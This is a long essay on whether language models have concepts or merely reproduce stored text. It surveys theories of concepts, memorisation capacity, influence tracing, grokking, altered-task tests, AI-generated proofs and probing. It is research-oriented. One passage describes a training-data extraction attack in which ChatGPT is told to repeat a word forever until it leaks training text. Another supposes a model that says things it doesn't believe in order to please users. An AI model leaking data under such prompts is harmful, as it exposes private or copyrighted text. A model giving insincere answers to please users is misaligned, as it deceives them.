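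In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed a looser account. People consider apples more typical fruit than plums, and they are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit. If the concept of fruit were a definition, this would be puzzling, since apples and plums both meet it. On the prototype theory, something falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties typical of that concept. One simple version gives each property a weight w and counts x as an instance if

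w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x) ≥ t,

where f is 1 if x has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and t is a threshold. Suppose the typical properties of a bird are flying, singing, having feathers, laying eggs and nesting in trees, all with a weight of 1. A robin scores five and an ostrich scores two. A threshold of two lets in the ostrich, but it also lets in butterflies, which fly and lay eggs. Giving feathers a weight of 3 and raising the threshold to four keeps the ostrich and removes the butterfly.

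If concepts were only prototypes, we would expect LLMs to have some, because neural networks are made of units that compute weighted sums. But prototypes work best for quick judgements. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look exactly like a raccoon is still a dog. Prototypes also combine badly. People think of a typical pet fish as brightly coloured, although neither the typical pet nor the typical fish is, and there is no typical chair bought on a Wednesday.

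The example of the dog and the raccoon is the best argument for psychology's "theory theory". Its supporters, including Susan Carey and Gregory Murphy, hold that concepts are parts of informal theories about how the world works. Children judge that the altered animal is a dog because they have a rudimentary biology, in which being a dog depends on what is inside the animal. Carey also describes children rebuilding their concepts as their theory of matter develops, and learning to distinguish weight from density, and air from nothing.

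On this account, to have a concept, a machine has to know how things are related and be able to use that knowledge to override a resemblance. For example, a child with even a crude theory of animals knows why a fried egg doesn't eat breakfast. Hofstadter was testing for something close to this kind of knowledge.

However, if the content of a concept depends on the whole theory around it, two people with different beliefs about dogs have different concepts of a dog, and a vet and a toddler may have no concept of a dog in common. An LLM with some strange beliefs about dogs would then lack our concept, as would any person whose beliefs about dogs differ from ours.

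### Symbols, abilities, roles and tracking

Jerry Fodor rejected all of these accounts. He held that the concept of a dog is a mental symbol with no internal structure. The symbol is about dogs because of how it is connected to them, whatever the thinker believes about them. This idea extends Saul Kripke's argument about names. Most people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If it turned out that he had stolen the proof from someone else, the name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, and people would have been wrong about him.

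Fodor thought that mental symbols combine according to a grammar, much as words do, so the content of a thought depends on its symbols and their arrangement. In *Having Concepts* (2004), he argues that having a concept means being able to think about the things in question "as such", rather than being able to sort them or draw certain inferences. A machine could therefore sort dogs and draw inferences about them perfectly but still lack the concept of a dog, if it had no symbol with the right connection to dogs.

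A symbol that has no parts can't be assembled from simpler ones, and it is hard to see how else anyone could learn it. *What Is a Concept?*, a survey of the theories, recounts how this problem led Fodor towards the view that nearly all ordinary concepts are innate. An LLM's weights start out random, so on that view it would presumably have no concepts. But few people believe that anyone is born with the concept of a carburettor, so the argument casts more doubt on Fodor's view than on whether LLMs have concepts.

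Philosophers such as Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny think that concepts are abilities. Having the concept of a cat might be the ability to tell cats from other things and draw sensible inferences about them. Dummett argued that mental representations don't explain what it is to have a concept, because we would still have to explain how someone understands the representation. On his view, we can judge whether a machine has a concept by what it can do, without looking inside it. Critics reply that abilities need explaining too, and that representations may well be the best explanation. The abilities view also does little to explain how a finite mind can think an unlimited number of thoughts.

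Another theory identifies a concept's content with its conceptual role, meaning its part in inference and its relations to other concepts. The concept of a bridge, for instance, might get its content from inferences such as "this is a bridge, so it spans something". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have argued that LLMs learn such roles from text. But Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that the philosopher Ned Block's original version of the theory also included links to the senses and action. They add that the statistical patterns a model learns might only imitate inferential roles. Conceptual roles also depend on everything else a thinker believes, so this theory shares the theory theory's problem with the vet and the toddler.

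For Ruth Millikan, the function of concepts is to let a creature recognise something when it meets it again and use what it learned before. A person can meet dogs by seeing them, hearing them bark or reading about them, and can use what they learned in one of these ways when they meet a dog in another. Margolis and Laurence (2019) write in *Notes to Concepts* that they used to class Millikan with the abilities view, but no longer do because the abilities she has in mind are abilities to produce and use representations. On her account, an LLM that had a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge should be able to use what it learned about the bridge under that name when a text describes the bridge without naming it.

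Some philosophers think several of these theories are right. On one such view, a person has one cat concept built like a prototype for quick sorting and another built like a theory for careful reasoning. Edouard Machery goes further, arguing that prototypes, theories and the rest have so little in common that psychologists should stop talking about concepts altogether. If he is right, we should ask which of these structures LLMs have instead of whether they have concepts. His critics answer that "concept" can still be a useful term for structures that serve similar functions, even if they are built differently.

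### The generality constraint

In 1982 the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thinking called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think, for any property G they have a conception of, that a is G, and, for any b they can think about, that b is F.

Suppose Ana can think that the Golden Gate Bridge is red and that Egypt is hot. According to Evans, she must also be able to think that the bridge is hot and that Egypt is red, though she doesn't have to believe either. If she has 50 concepts, 20 of things and 30 of properties, she can have 600 such thoughts.

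Somebody who had only memorised sentences would have to learn all 600 separately. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn illustrated this with a phrase book. A tourist could learn from it how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. The constraint is therefore directly relevant to the difference between having concepts and having a large stock of text.

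How demanding the generality constraint is depends on what counts as being able to have a thought, what counts as having one, and which new combinations are required. Clapp and Duhau show in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that anyone who uses the constraint has to settle these questions.

Having a thought might require only recognising that the corresponding sentence is grammatical. An LLM easily meets this requirement, since it can write grammatical sentences about anything, but that shows very little. Having a thought might instead require knowing what would make it true, but then people fail too for some grammatical sentences. Everyone understands "Obama passed the health care bill", but without some special context people have no idea what would make the equally grammatical "The health care bill passed Obama" true.

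Evans restricted the constraint to properties of a suitable kind for the thing in question, so somebody who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. GPT-3 went beyond this requirement when it wrote that President Obama is not a prime number. Evans also allowed that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms".

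Clapp and Duhau conclude that the constraint is implausible on its strictest reading and close to trivial on its most lax. *The generality of particular thought* also argues against a strong version and for a weaker one. Evans meant the constraint as a condition on theories of human thought, but Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp have used it as a test of whether a creature has conceptual thought. A fair version of that test for machines would pass ordinary people and fail a phrase book.

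### Shea's account, and what chatbots lack

Nicholas Shea, a philosopher at the University of London, begins with examples of concepts instead of a definition. When people deliberate, they build thoughts from elements that seem to combine freely, and Shea calls those elements "concepts", whatever they turn out to be. In *Concepts as plug & play devices* (2022), he complains that research has focused on categorisation, in which somebody sees a thing and decides what it is. Thinking often starts from another thought instead.

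Somebody in a shop wondering whether a piano will go through their front door can combine the concepts of the piano and the door even if they have never done so before. Each concept also gives them access to a lot of stored information, some of it visual or to do with movement, which they can use to imagine tilting the piano. In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), Shea argues that concepts connect specialised systems for seeing, moving, feeling and evaluating with a general ability to combine anything with anything.

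In a commentary on the book *Distinctively Human*, Sarah Fisher argued that LLMs fail a test for genuinely having concepts because they process only linguistic form and lack the systems for experience that human concepts connect to.

In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, his reply to commentators, Shea agrees with her that current systems can't run the simulations that people do, but he sees no need to make that ability a condition for having concepts. He says "concept" is a theoretical term that can be defined in more than one way. A wide definition could require everything in his account of human thinking, including working memory, control of attention, monitoring of one's own thinking, and a "global playground" in which different specialised representations fit together into one picture of a situation. A narrow definition could require only the general ability to combine, which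 would cover many more systems, including young children, computational systems and perhaps some animals. But having concepts in this narrow sense would not bring the powerful kinds of inference that people are capable of.

Whichever definition one prefers, Shea thinks people and LLM chatbots differ deeply, because chatbots don't combine general-purpose reasoning with specialised simulation. In his view, this combination lets people partly avoid and partly solve the frame problem, which is how to work out which of the many things one knows are relevant in a given situation.

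He is less sure how long the difference will last. An LLM that has learned from text which colours resemble each other might already have a specialised system it could use for something like visual simulation. Developers can also add pictures, video or a robot body. He thinks the global playground might come soon or be far beyond any system now in prospect.

Each of Shea's definitions comes with an account of what having concepts in that sense would explain, so his answer isn't a dodge, even though it makes the question depend on a choice of words. His answer also shows how strong Hofstadter's claim was. Anyone who says flatly that GPT-3 had no concepts has to deny that it had them even in the narrow sense, and its lack of a body or feelings can't support that denial.

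### Five tests

Most of what these theories require comes down to five tests:

1. One internal state covers many presentations of a thing, such as its name, its name in another language and a description that leaves the name out.
2. The state helps to cause the output.
3. It supports correct use across different tasks and in new combinations.
4. It stretches to new cases.
5. It refers to something.

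Fodor and Millikan both require a single mental state that covers many presentations of the same thing. For Fodor this state is a symbol, and for Millikan it is what allows a creature to collect information about one thing over time. Supporters of prototypes and theories also need at least one such state if they take concepts to be representations, but Dummett doesn't. People quite often fail a strict version of this requirement. Somebody might have gone to school with Eric Blair and later read all of George Orwell's novels without realising that they were the same man. And if people have one concept of cat for quick sorting and another for careful reasoning, no single state serves both purposes.

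Everyone who takes concepts to be representations also requires the state to help cause the output, because a representation is something the system uses. Information can sit in a model's activations without affecting anything the model writes. Daniel Dennett's example of zebras, which seems to challenge this requirement, is about beliefs rather than concepts. Most people believe that zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, but they have probably never had an internal state that represents this until somebody asks. They can work out the answer on the spot because they already have the concepts of a zebra and an overcoat.

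The most widely supported criterion for having a concept is using it correctly across tasks and in new combinations. Evans, Fodor and Shea all emphasise combination, and the abilities view and the conceptual role view are largely about correct use. The prototype theory has trouble explaining combination, as the pet fish example shows. People don't reliably meet this criterion either. As Millière and Buckner describe, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. They also find a well-known logic puzzle easier when it is about catching underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers, although the logic is the same. LLMs make similar mistakes, so such mistakes don't show that a model has no concepts, unless they also show that people have none.

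Stretching a concept to new cases matters most to Hofstadter. In *Surfaces and Essences*, he and Emmanuel Sander argue that even calling something a chair involves an analogy with earlier chairs. The prototype theory and the theory theory also require some stretching, because a new animal may resemble the familiar ones only slightly, or resemble the wrong ones. Neither definitions nor Fodor's symbols need to stretch to cover new cases. People find it harder to apply a concept to less typical cases, even familiar ones. For example, they take longer to classify a plum as a fruit than to classify an apple as one.

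Fodor and Millikan also require reference, since they think a concept gets its content from its relation to the world. The conceptual role view doesn't require it, at least in its pure form. People have concepts of Pegasus and of perpetual motion machines, neither of which exists, so this requirement can only sensibly apply to concepts of things that do exist. Someone can also refer to a thing while being badly wrong about it, as Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmitt shows, so a model's mistakes about bridges don't prove that it fails to refer to them.

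### Whether behaviour alone could settle the matter

Two of these tests are about internal states, so if those tests matter, we can't tell whether a model has concepts just by observing what it writes. Philosophers called interpretationists would disagree, because they hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Dennett, who held a view of this kind, gave the example of a chess computer that "thinks" it should get its queen out early. That may be the best way to predict its moves, even though the programmers know that nothing in the program represents this rule.

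Interpretationism is a theory about beliefs and desires, but it has consequences for concepts, because nobody can believe that bridges are expensive without having the concept of a bridge.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine to refute the idea that behaviour settles whether something is intelligent. Only finitely many conversations of limited length are possible, so programmers could in principle write down every one in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, but it only looks up replies, and all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on "the character of the internal information processing that produces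 it".

Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. If only ten tokens were sensible at each point, a conversation of 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph, would have 10¹⁰⁰ sensible versions, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument still stands, because it is about what intelligence is, and for that a merely conceivable machine is enough. But the impossibility of building the machine limits what his argument shows about real systems. A machine of ordinary size that conversed sensibly about anything at all would have to be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, and in that sense behaviour can be very good evidence of what is happening inside.

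Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's argument for a different reason. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour rather than from its inner workings. If so, the example gives us no reason to examine the inner workings. However, Block stipulates that the machine would behave like an intelligent being in every possible situation, so it is hard to see what behaviour could reveal its lack of intelligence.

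The main alternative to interpretationism is representationalism, which Fodor and Fred Dretske defended. On this view, having a belief requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare LLMs with both views. They collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

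- The state carries information about the world.
- It affects what the system does.
- It takes part in reasoning that resembles ordinary human reasoning.
- The relations between states mirror the relations between the things they represent.
- Some process of selection, such as evolution, produced it.

They argue that LLMs meet all five conditions, counting training as selection because it keeps the weights that predict well. They also admit that the conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. Beckmann and Queloz similarly divide understanding in LLMs into three tiers.

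Selection is on the list largely because it helps explain how a representation can be mistaken. Suppose that flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes trigger it too. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents flies-or-bees, and the frog can never be wrong. Many philosophers therefore say that the state represents what it is *supposed* to respond to, and that evolution determines what that is.

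Millière and Buckner show how researchers could test whether a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject has misrepresented the subject. They could check whether the model's activations wrongly encode the subject as plural, and then correct only that information. If the model now writes a singular verb, its mistake probably came from misrepresenting the subject. But the experiment alone doesn't show that those activations are supposed to represent number. Showing that requires a theory of what training selected them to do.

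Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that LLMs have representations, but not that they have beliefs and desires. Their main worry is that a slight change in a question can make a model behave very differently. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own goals. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it by saying things it doesn't believe. The second suggestion is hard to test because a desire to please could explain almost any answer. But this instability is a smaller problem for concepts than for beliefs. Someone who tells one friend that a bridge is beautiful and another that it is ugly may have no settled opinion about the bridge, but clearly knows what a bridge is. The problem would be more serious if a small change in wording altered what the model took a bridge to be.

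Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a more confident view, which doesn't require looking inside the model. As Millière and Buckner explain it, people routinely say that LLMs answer questions and mean it literally, and answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. But people would also say that GPT-3 answered Hofstadter's question about when the Golden Gate Bridge crossed Egypt. It would be odd to infer that GPT-3 had a belief about the date, when it gave a different date the next time somebody asked.

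Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists are in a better position to settle the matter than interpretationists are. Researchers have less evidence about how LLMs behave than about how people behave, but they can read and alter every number inside a model, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain.

Behaviour is still useful evidence if researchers choose the tests well. Millière and Buckner distinguish a system's performance on a task from its underlying competence. A model can answer correctly because it saw the question in training, or incorrectly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as when it detects that a problem is impossible but answers anyway. Like Sejnowski, they deny that LLMs merely look up stored text, as Block's machine does. But a model could fall between a lookup table and a thinker with concepts, blending stored answers to handle questions that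 resemble its training examples and failing on questions that don't. To rule this out, researchers need questions that are new to the model, so they have to know what was in its training data and how much of that it has kept.

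## How much of a model's output is stored text

A model can keep only as much of its training text as its weights have room for. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that room by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × log₂ 2048 = 704 bits of information. After training, the researchers worked out how many bits it would take to write down all the strings with the help of the model's predictions, and counted the saving as memorised:

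memorised bits = bits needed without the model − bits needed with it.

As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total rose until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. This figure is rough, since the largest models in the experiment had about 20 million weights and GPT-3 has almost 9,000 times as many. An earlier estimate they cite was about 2 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives only about 0.8 for its small networks. Using 3.6 for larger models therefore favors the view that they store their text.

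### Whether the training text would fit

The room a model has for each token it trained on is

bits per token = (bits per weight × number of weights) / number of training tokens.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, that comes to 3.6 × 175 / 300 = 2.1 bits per token. A plain text file uses about 8 bits per character, or nearly 40 for a token of average length, so GPT-3 seems to have had room for about a twentieth of its training text. This is Sejnowski's argument that such networks train on far more text than they could memorise.

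Someone who can guess most of a text needs to store only the parts they would guess wrong. In the most efficient code, a token to which a model assigns probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so a token with probability close to 1 takes almost no storage. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used this to measure how far LLMs can compress English. After the first few thousand characters of a web page, the rest takes less than half a bit per character. At 4.79 characters per token, the average for one of their models, that is at most about 2.4 bits per token.

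GPT-3 had room for nearly nine tenths of its training text. It may have had room for all of it, because some of the 300 billion training tokens were repeats. According to Brown and colleagues, training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the largest collection of web pages. Their figures imply about 238 billion distinct tokens, with 2.6 bits available for each.

GPT-3 surely didn't store all of its training text. The opening of a document takes more bits than the rest, and so does poetry. The weights also have to support everything else the model does, and at 2 bits per weight the capacity falls to about 1.5 bits per distinct token. But the capacity argument doesn't rule out that GPT-3 stored most of its text, so it is a weak reply to Hofstadter about the model he was discussing. His side also has a problem, because text takes so few bits only for a system that already predicts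 it very well. A system with such a compact store must therefore have learned more than the text it stores.

The table adds two newer models, which differ from the older ones. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the token count for Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Scheibner and colleagues give the count for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B.

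| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Room per token | Share of the text that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.1 bits | 88% |
| Olmo 7B | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 0.004 bits | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 0.0008 bits | 0.03% |

Qwen3 8B could not plausibly store all its training text. Each of its weights usually takes up 16 bits, and even if every bit held text, there would be less than 0.004 bits per token of training data. Repeated text reduces the storage needed a little, but the data would have to consist almost entirely of repeats to fit.

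Qwen3 8B could still hold about 12 billion tokens if it used its weights only to store text, which is four times the Wikipedia text that GPT-3 trained on. It can't have stored most of its training text, but it could have stored a good deal of what people are likely to ask about.

### What models reproduce word for word

Researchers usually test for stored text by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the exact words. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues used a test of this kind and found that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models reproduced more, and models were more likely to reproduce passages they had seen many times.

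Training a model to chat hides this text without removing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it would stop repeating the word and sometimes print pieces of its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 worth of queries.

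Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* book and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost entirely, but had not memorised most of the books they tested. One would expect this from a model with limited capacity whose training data contains many copies of famous books and many quotations from them.

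In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots ordinary requests, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, rather than trying to make them recite as the researchers above did. Up to 15% of the output overlapped with text on the internet, counting only matches of at least 50 characters, or around ten words. Text that people wrote for the same kinds of task overlapped less. Counting these matches is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring how much of a chatbot's output is stored text, but the count includes stock phrases as well as copied ones and misses close paraphrases.

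A model can reproduce a passage without having stored it. Morris and colleagues point out that a model may correctly say what 2¹⁰⁰ is because it saw the answer or because it can multiply. To test for this, they trained models on web text with all duplicates removed, then gave them 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they could produce the next 32. Models trained on very little data could complete every training passage. Models trained on a lot of data completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so their remaining successes came from text that was easy to predict.

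In the same experiments, models stored passages until they ran out of room, and then stored less about each one while getting better at predicting new text. One explanation Morris and colleagues mention is that a model that can't store passages separately has to share information between them. The shared information isn't a copy of any one passage.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

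Extraction tests measure what a model *can* recite. For an ordinary answer, knowing which documents it came from would be more useful. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the trillions of tokens that its Olmo models trained on and, in a few seconds, highlights the parts of an answer that appear there word for word.

Verbatim matches between a model's output and its training data are common, but interpreting them takes judgement. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model calculates how many ways there are to choose four things from ten, and its line of working appears verbatim in the training data. The model may have remembered the line. But there are only a few ways to write the formula and one correct result, so a model that worked it out would have written the same thing. A search for verbatim matches also misses training text that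 influenced the output without being reproduced word for word.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much a model's answer would have changed if a given document had counted for more or less in training. They did this for five million training documents and two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

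The most influential documents for a factual question generally contained the answer, and each question had its own set. For the mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Many of these documents explained the procedure or contained code that carried it out.

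So "absorbed text" describes the same model's factual answers quite well but its mathematical answers badly. People likewise look up or remember a mountain's height but work out a slope. The evidence is limited because the method only approximates influence and five million documents are a small part of the models' training data. Learning a procedure from worked examples also falls well short of understanding it.

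A model can memorise a fact without memorising a sentence that states it. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) took facts about ordinary things like dogs, replaced the names with invented ones, and trained four models on sentences stating the altered facts. They then tested the models with sentence patterns left out of the training. The models gave the right completion an average probability of between 0.58 and 0.89, depending on the model and on what else it had learned alongside these facts. They had no stored sentence to continue, but the new patterns differed from the old ones only in wording.

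### How a network passes from a table to a rule

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether LLM behaviour is driven partly by representations or entirely by memorisation and "stochastic table look-up". A single clear case of something else would refute the second view, and the clearest so far comes from a network much too small to write prose.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right and nearly all the others wrong, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After thousands more passes over the same sums with no visible progress, it came to get almost all the unseen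 sums right too. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

The researchers then worked out what the network was doing. It turned each number into an angle, as on a clock face, with w = 2πk/113 for a few whole numbers k. It combined the two angles by a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

together with the matching rule for sines. It then gave each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). When c is the right answer, every one of these cosines equals 1. For any wrong answer, the cosines for different values of k mostly fail to line up, so the total is lower.

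Removing the parts of the calculation that used these few values of k ruined the network's answers, while removing everything else slightly improved them. This is good evidence that the network was using the rule and that what remained of the table only made its answers slightly worse.

The rule formed slowly while the table was still producing the answers, and the scores jumped when training removed the table. The training included a penalty on large weights, which favours a compact rule over thousands of separate entries. For much of its training, the network contained both a table and a rule, so finding memorised answers in a network doesn't show that it lacks a rule.

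How far this applies to LLMs is uncertain. The small network was trained on the same sums thousands of times, whereas an LLM is trained on most of its text about once, and few topics have a rule this neat. Large models may do even arithmetic by combining partial rules. But the experiment does establish that gradient descent can turn a list of examples into a general method without anyone building the method in.

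### Changing the task

If a model has only stored answers, it should fail when a familiar task changes slightly. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a mild version of this test from the start, asking it to add three-digit numbers. With a few examples in the prompt, it got about 80% right, and it wasn't looking up the sums. When the researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the addition problems, they found only 17. Its mistakes also included forgetting to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating rather than in remembering.

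In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made larger changes, altering a rule in each of eleven tasks that models did well on. In base 9, for example, 27 + 62 is 100, because each column carries at nine instead of ten. Other tasks used a version of Python that numbers list items from one, and chess games in which the knights and bishops had swapped places. They also checked that the models could follow the new rule, for instance by asking for the number after a given one in base 9.

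GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 and much less well in base 9. Its performance dropped similarly on the other tasks, though it usually still did better than chance. A table of memorised sums would have been useless in base 9, and a general grasp of place value would have worked about equally well in both bases, so GPT-4 seems to have had something in between. People would also do worse in base 9, particularly if they had to answer quickly, but someone who understands carrying can work out the answer with time and paper.

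A related test varies how likely the correct answer is as text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when the sequence was unlikely. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so GPT-4 must have been relying partly on how likely the sequence was.

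In 2024 the same group repeated such tests with OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first, but it still did somewhat better when the answer was a likely piece of text. The gap between familiar and altered tasks therefore isn't a fixed feature of language models, although o1's remaining errors had the same source as GPT-4's. Researchers have since altered letter-string puzzles in a similar way, with disputed results.

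### Mathematics that nobody had written down

An altered task may still resemble something in the training data. Brown and colleagues had to drop several tests of GPT-3 for this reason. An unsolved mathematical problem mostly avoids this difficulty, because nobody has published a solution that the model could have absorbed.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that 42% of those it made progress on came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly finding single objects that break a rule. It also proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, never have a real part above 7/8.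 Nobody had previously been able to exclude a strip of any fixed width.

Then, in papers dated December 4, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere also has the ordinary sphere's smooth structure, which determines which curves and surfaces in it count as smooth. OpenAI's papers describe a space with the same topology but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, and that the papers also argue there are infinitely many.

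A system that only looked up text would have had a one in two chance of guessing that the conjecture was false, but it could not have looked up the proof. Using Lean also removes a suspicion about most evidence on LLMs, that readers supply the meaning of fluent writing themselves, as Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, and the fluency of the writing does not affect the result.

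A better reply in defence of the absorbed-text view is that the model combined methods it had read about. This reply has considerable merit. The mathematician Kim Morrison helped to define "lasagna modules", which use algebra first developed for knots to tell four-dimensional spaces apart. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that one of OpenAI's two proofs uses these modules and follows a research programme that Morrison contributed to. Lean checked the other proof, which uses monopoles. Leech and colleagues likewise report that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes.

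It can be hard to tell how much the model borrowed. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) warn in *oai-math-revised*, a call for volunteers to improve the papers, that the citations can be incomplete. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about where an earlier OpenAI proof came from, all of which the company denied. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complains that these models learned to reason by copying reasoning that mathematicians had made available for free.

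If all of this is right and every proof recombines known methods, "absorbed text" cannot mean text that the model looks up. It can only mean that the model got its materials from reading, which is also true of mathematicians. Roman Sauer, another contributor to the same collection, writes that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. One of Sauer's own is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions deeply creative. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, goes further and credits all 372 results with "clever new ideas".

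Whether to call the ideas new is partly a matter of taste. The concession matters more, because applying a known method to a problem where nobody has used it means combining elements that no text has combined, in a way that fits what each means for the other. This is close to the general combining ability that Shea's narrow definition of having concepts requires.

The model probably did not find these results by shuffling methods at random until something passed. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Suppose a proof has 100 points at which two continuations look equally reasonable and only one works. There are then 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways through it, and 20 million tokens could cover only a negligible fraction of them. The search can be much shorter if the model abandons hopeless paths early, but then something in the model has to distinguish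 them from promising ones, on a problem that nobody has solved.

People may have supplied some of that guidance. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, working with internal Claude models. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the formal proof as an archive of 17 million lines of Lean. The proof is the most famous of the year's results, but it is not the best evidence about what a model can do by itself. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a number theorist's blog post, says that Alpöge's record probably reflects both skill in steering AI and access to better models.

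Epoch AI counts a problem in *open problems*, its benchmark of unsolved problems, as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It rejected a solution whose authors said that nobody could draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the model's. Under this standard, a proof written largely by a model might not count, because the decisive combination of methods could have come from a person.

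## Finding representations that stand for things inside a model

A model producing a proof that nobody had written down is good evidence that it does more than look up text, but weaker evidence that anything inside it stands for a particular thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model's sentences about the bridge could come from one internal state that stands for it, or from thousands of separate rules about which words follow which. To tell these apart, researchers look for a pattern in the activations that occurs when a text is about the bridge, however the text refers to it, and not otherwise.

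### Probes

One way to look is to train a probe. To find out whether a model represents which continent a city is on, researchers can give it sentences about several thousand cities, record an activation for each, and label each one "Europe" or "elsewhere". The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, learns a weight for every number in the activation and computes

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b),

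where h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If p is close to 1 for European cities that the probe has never seen and close to 0 for other new cities, the activations carry information about the continent. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, mention a study that used linear probes to find longitude, latitude and particular historical periods in Meta's Llama 2.

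Testing the probe on new cities matters because, if each activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any labels for 4,000 cities, even labels chosen by coin toss.

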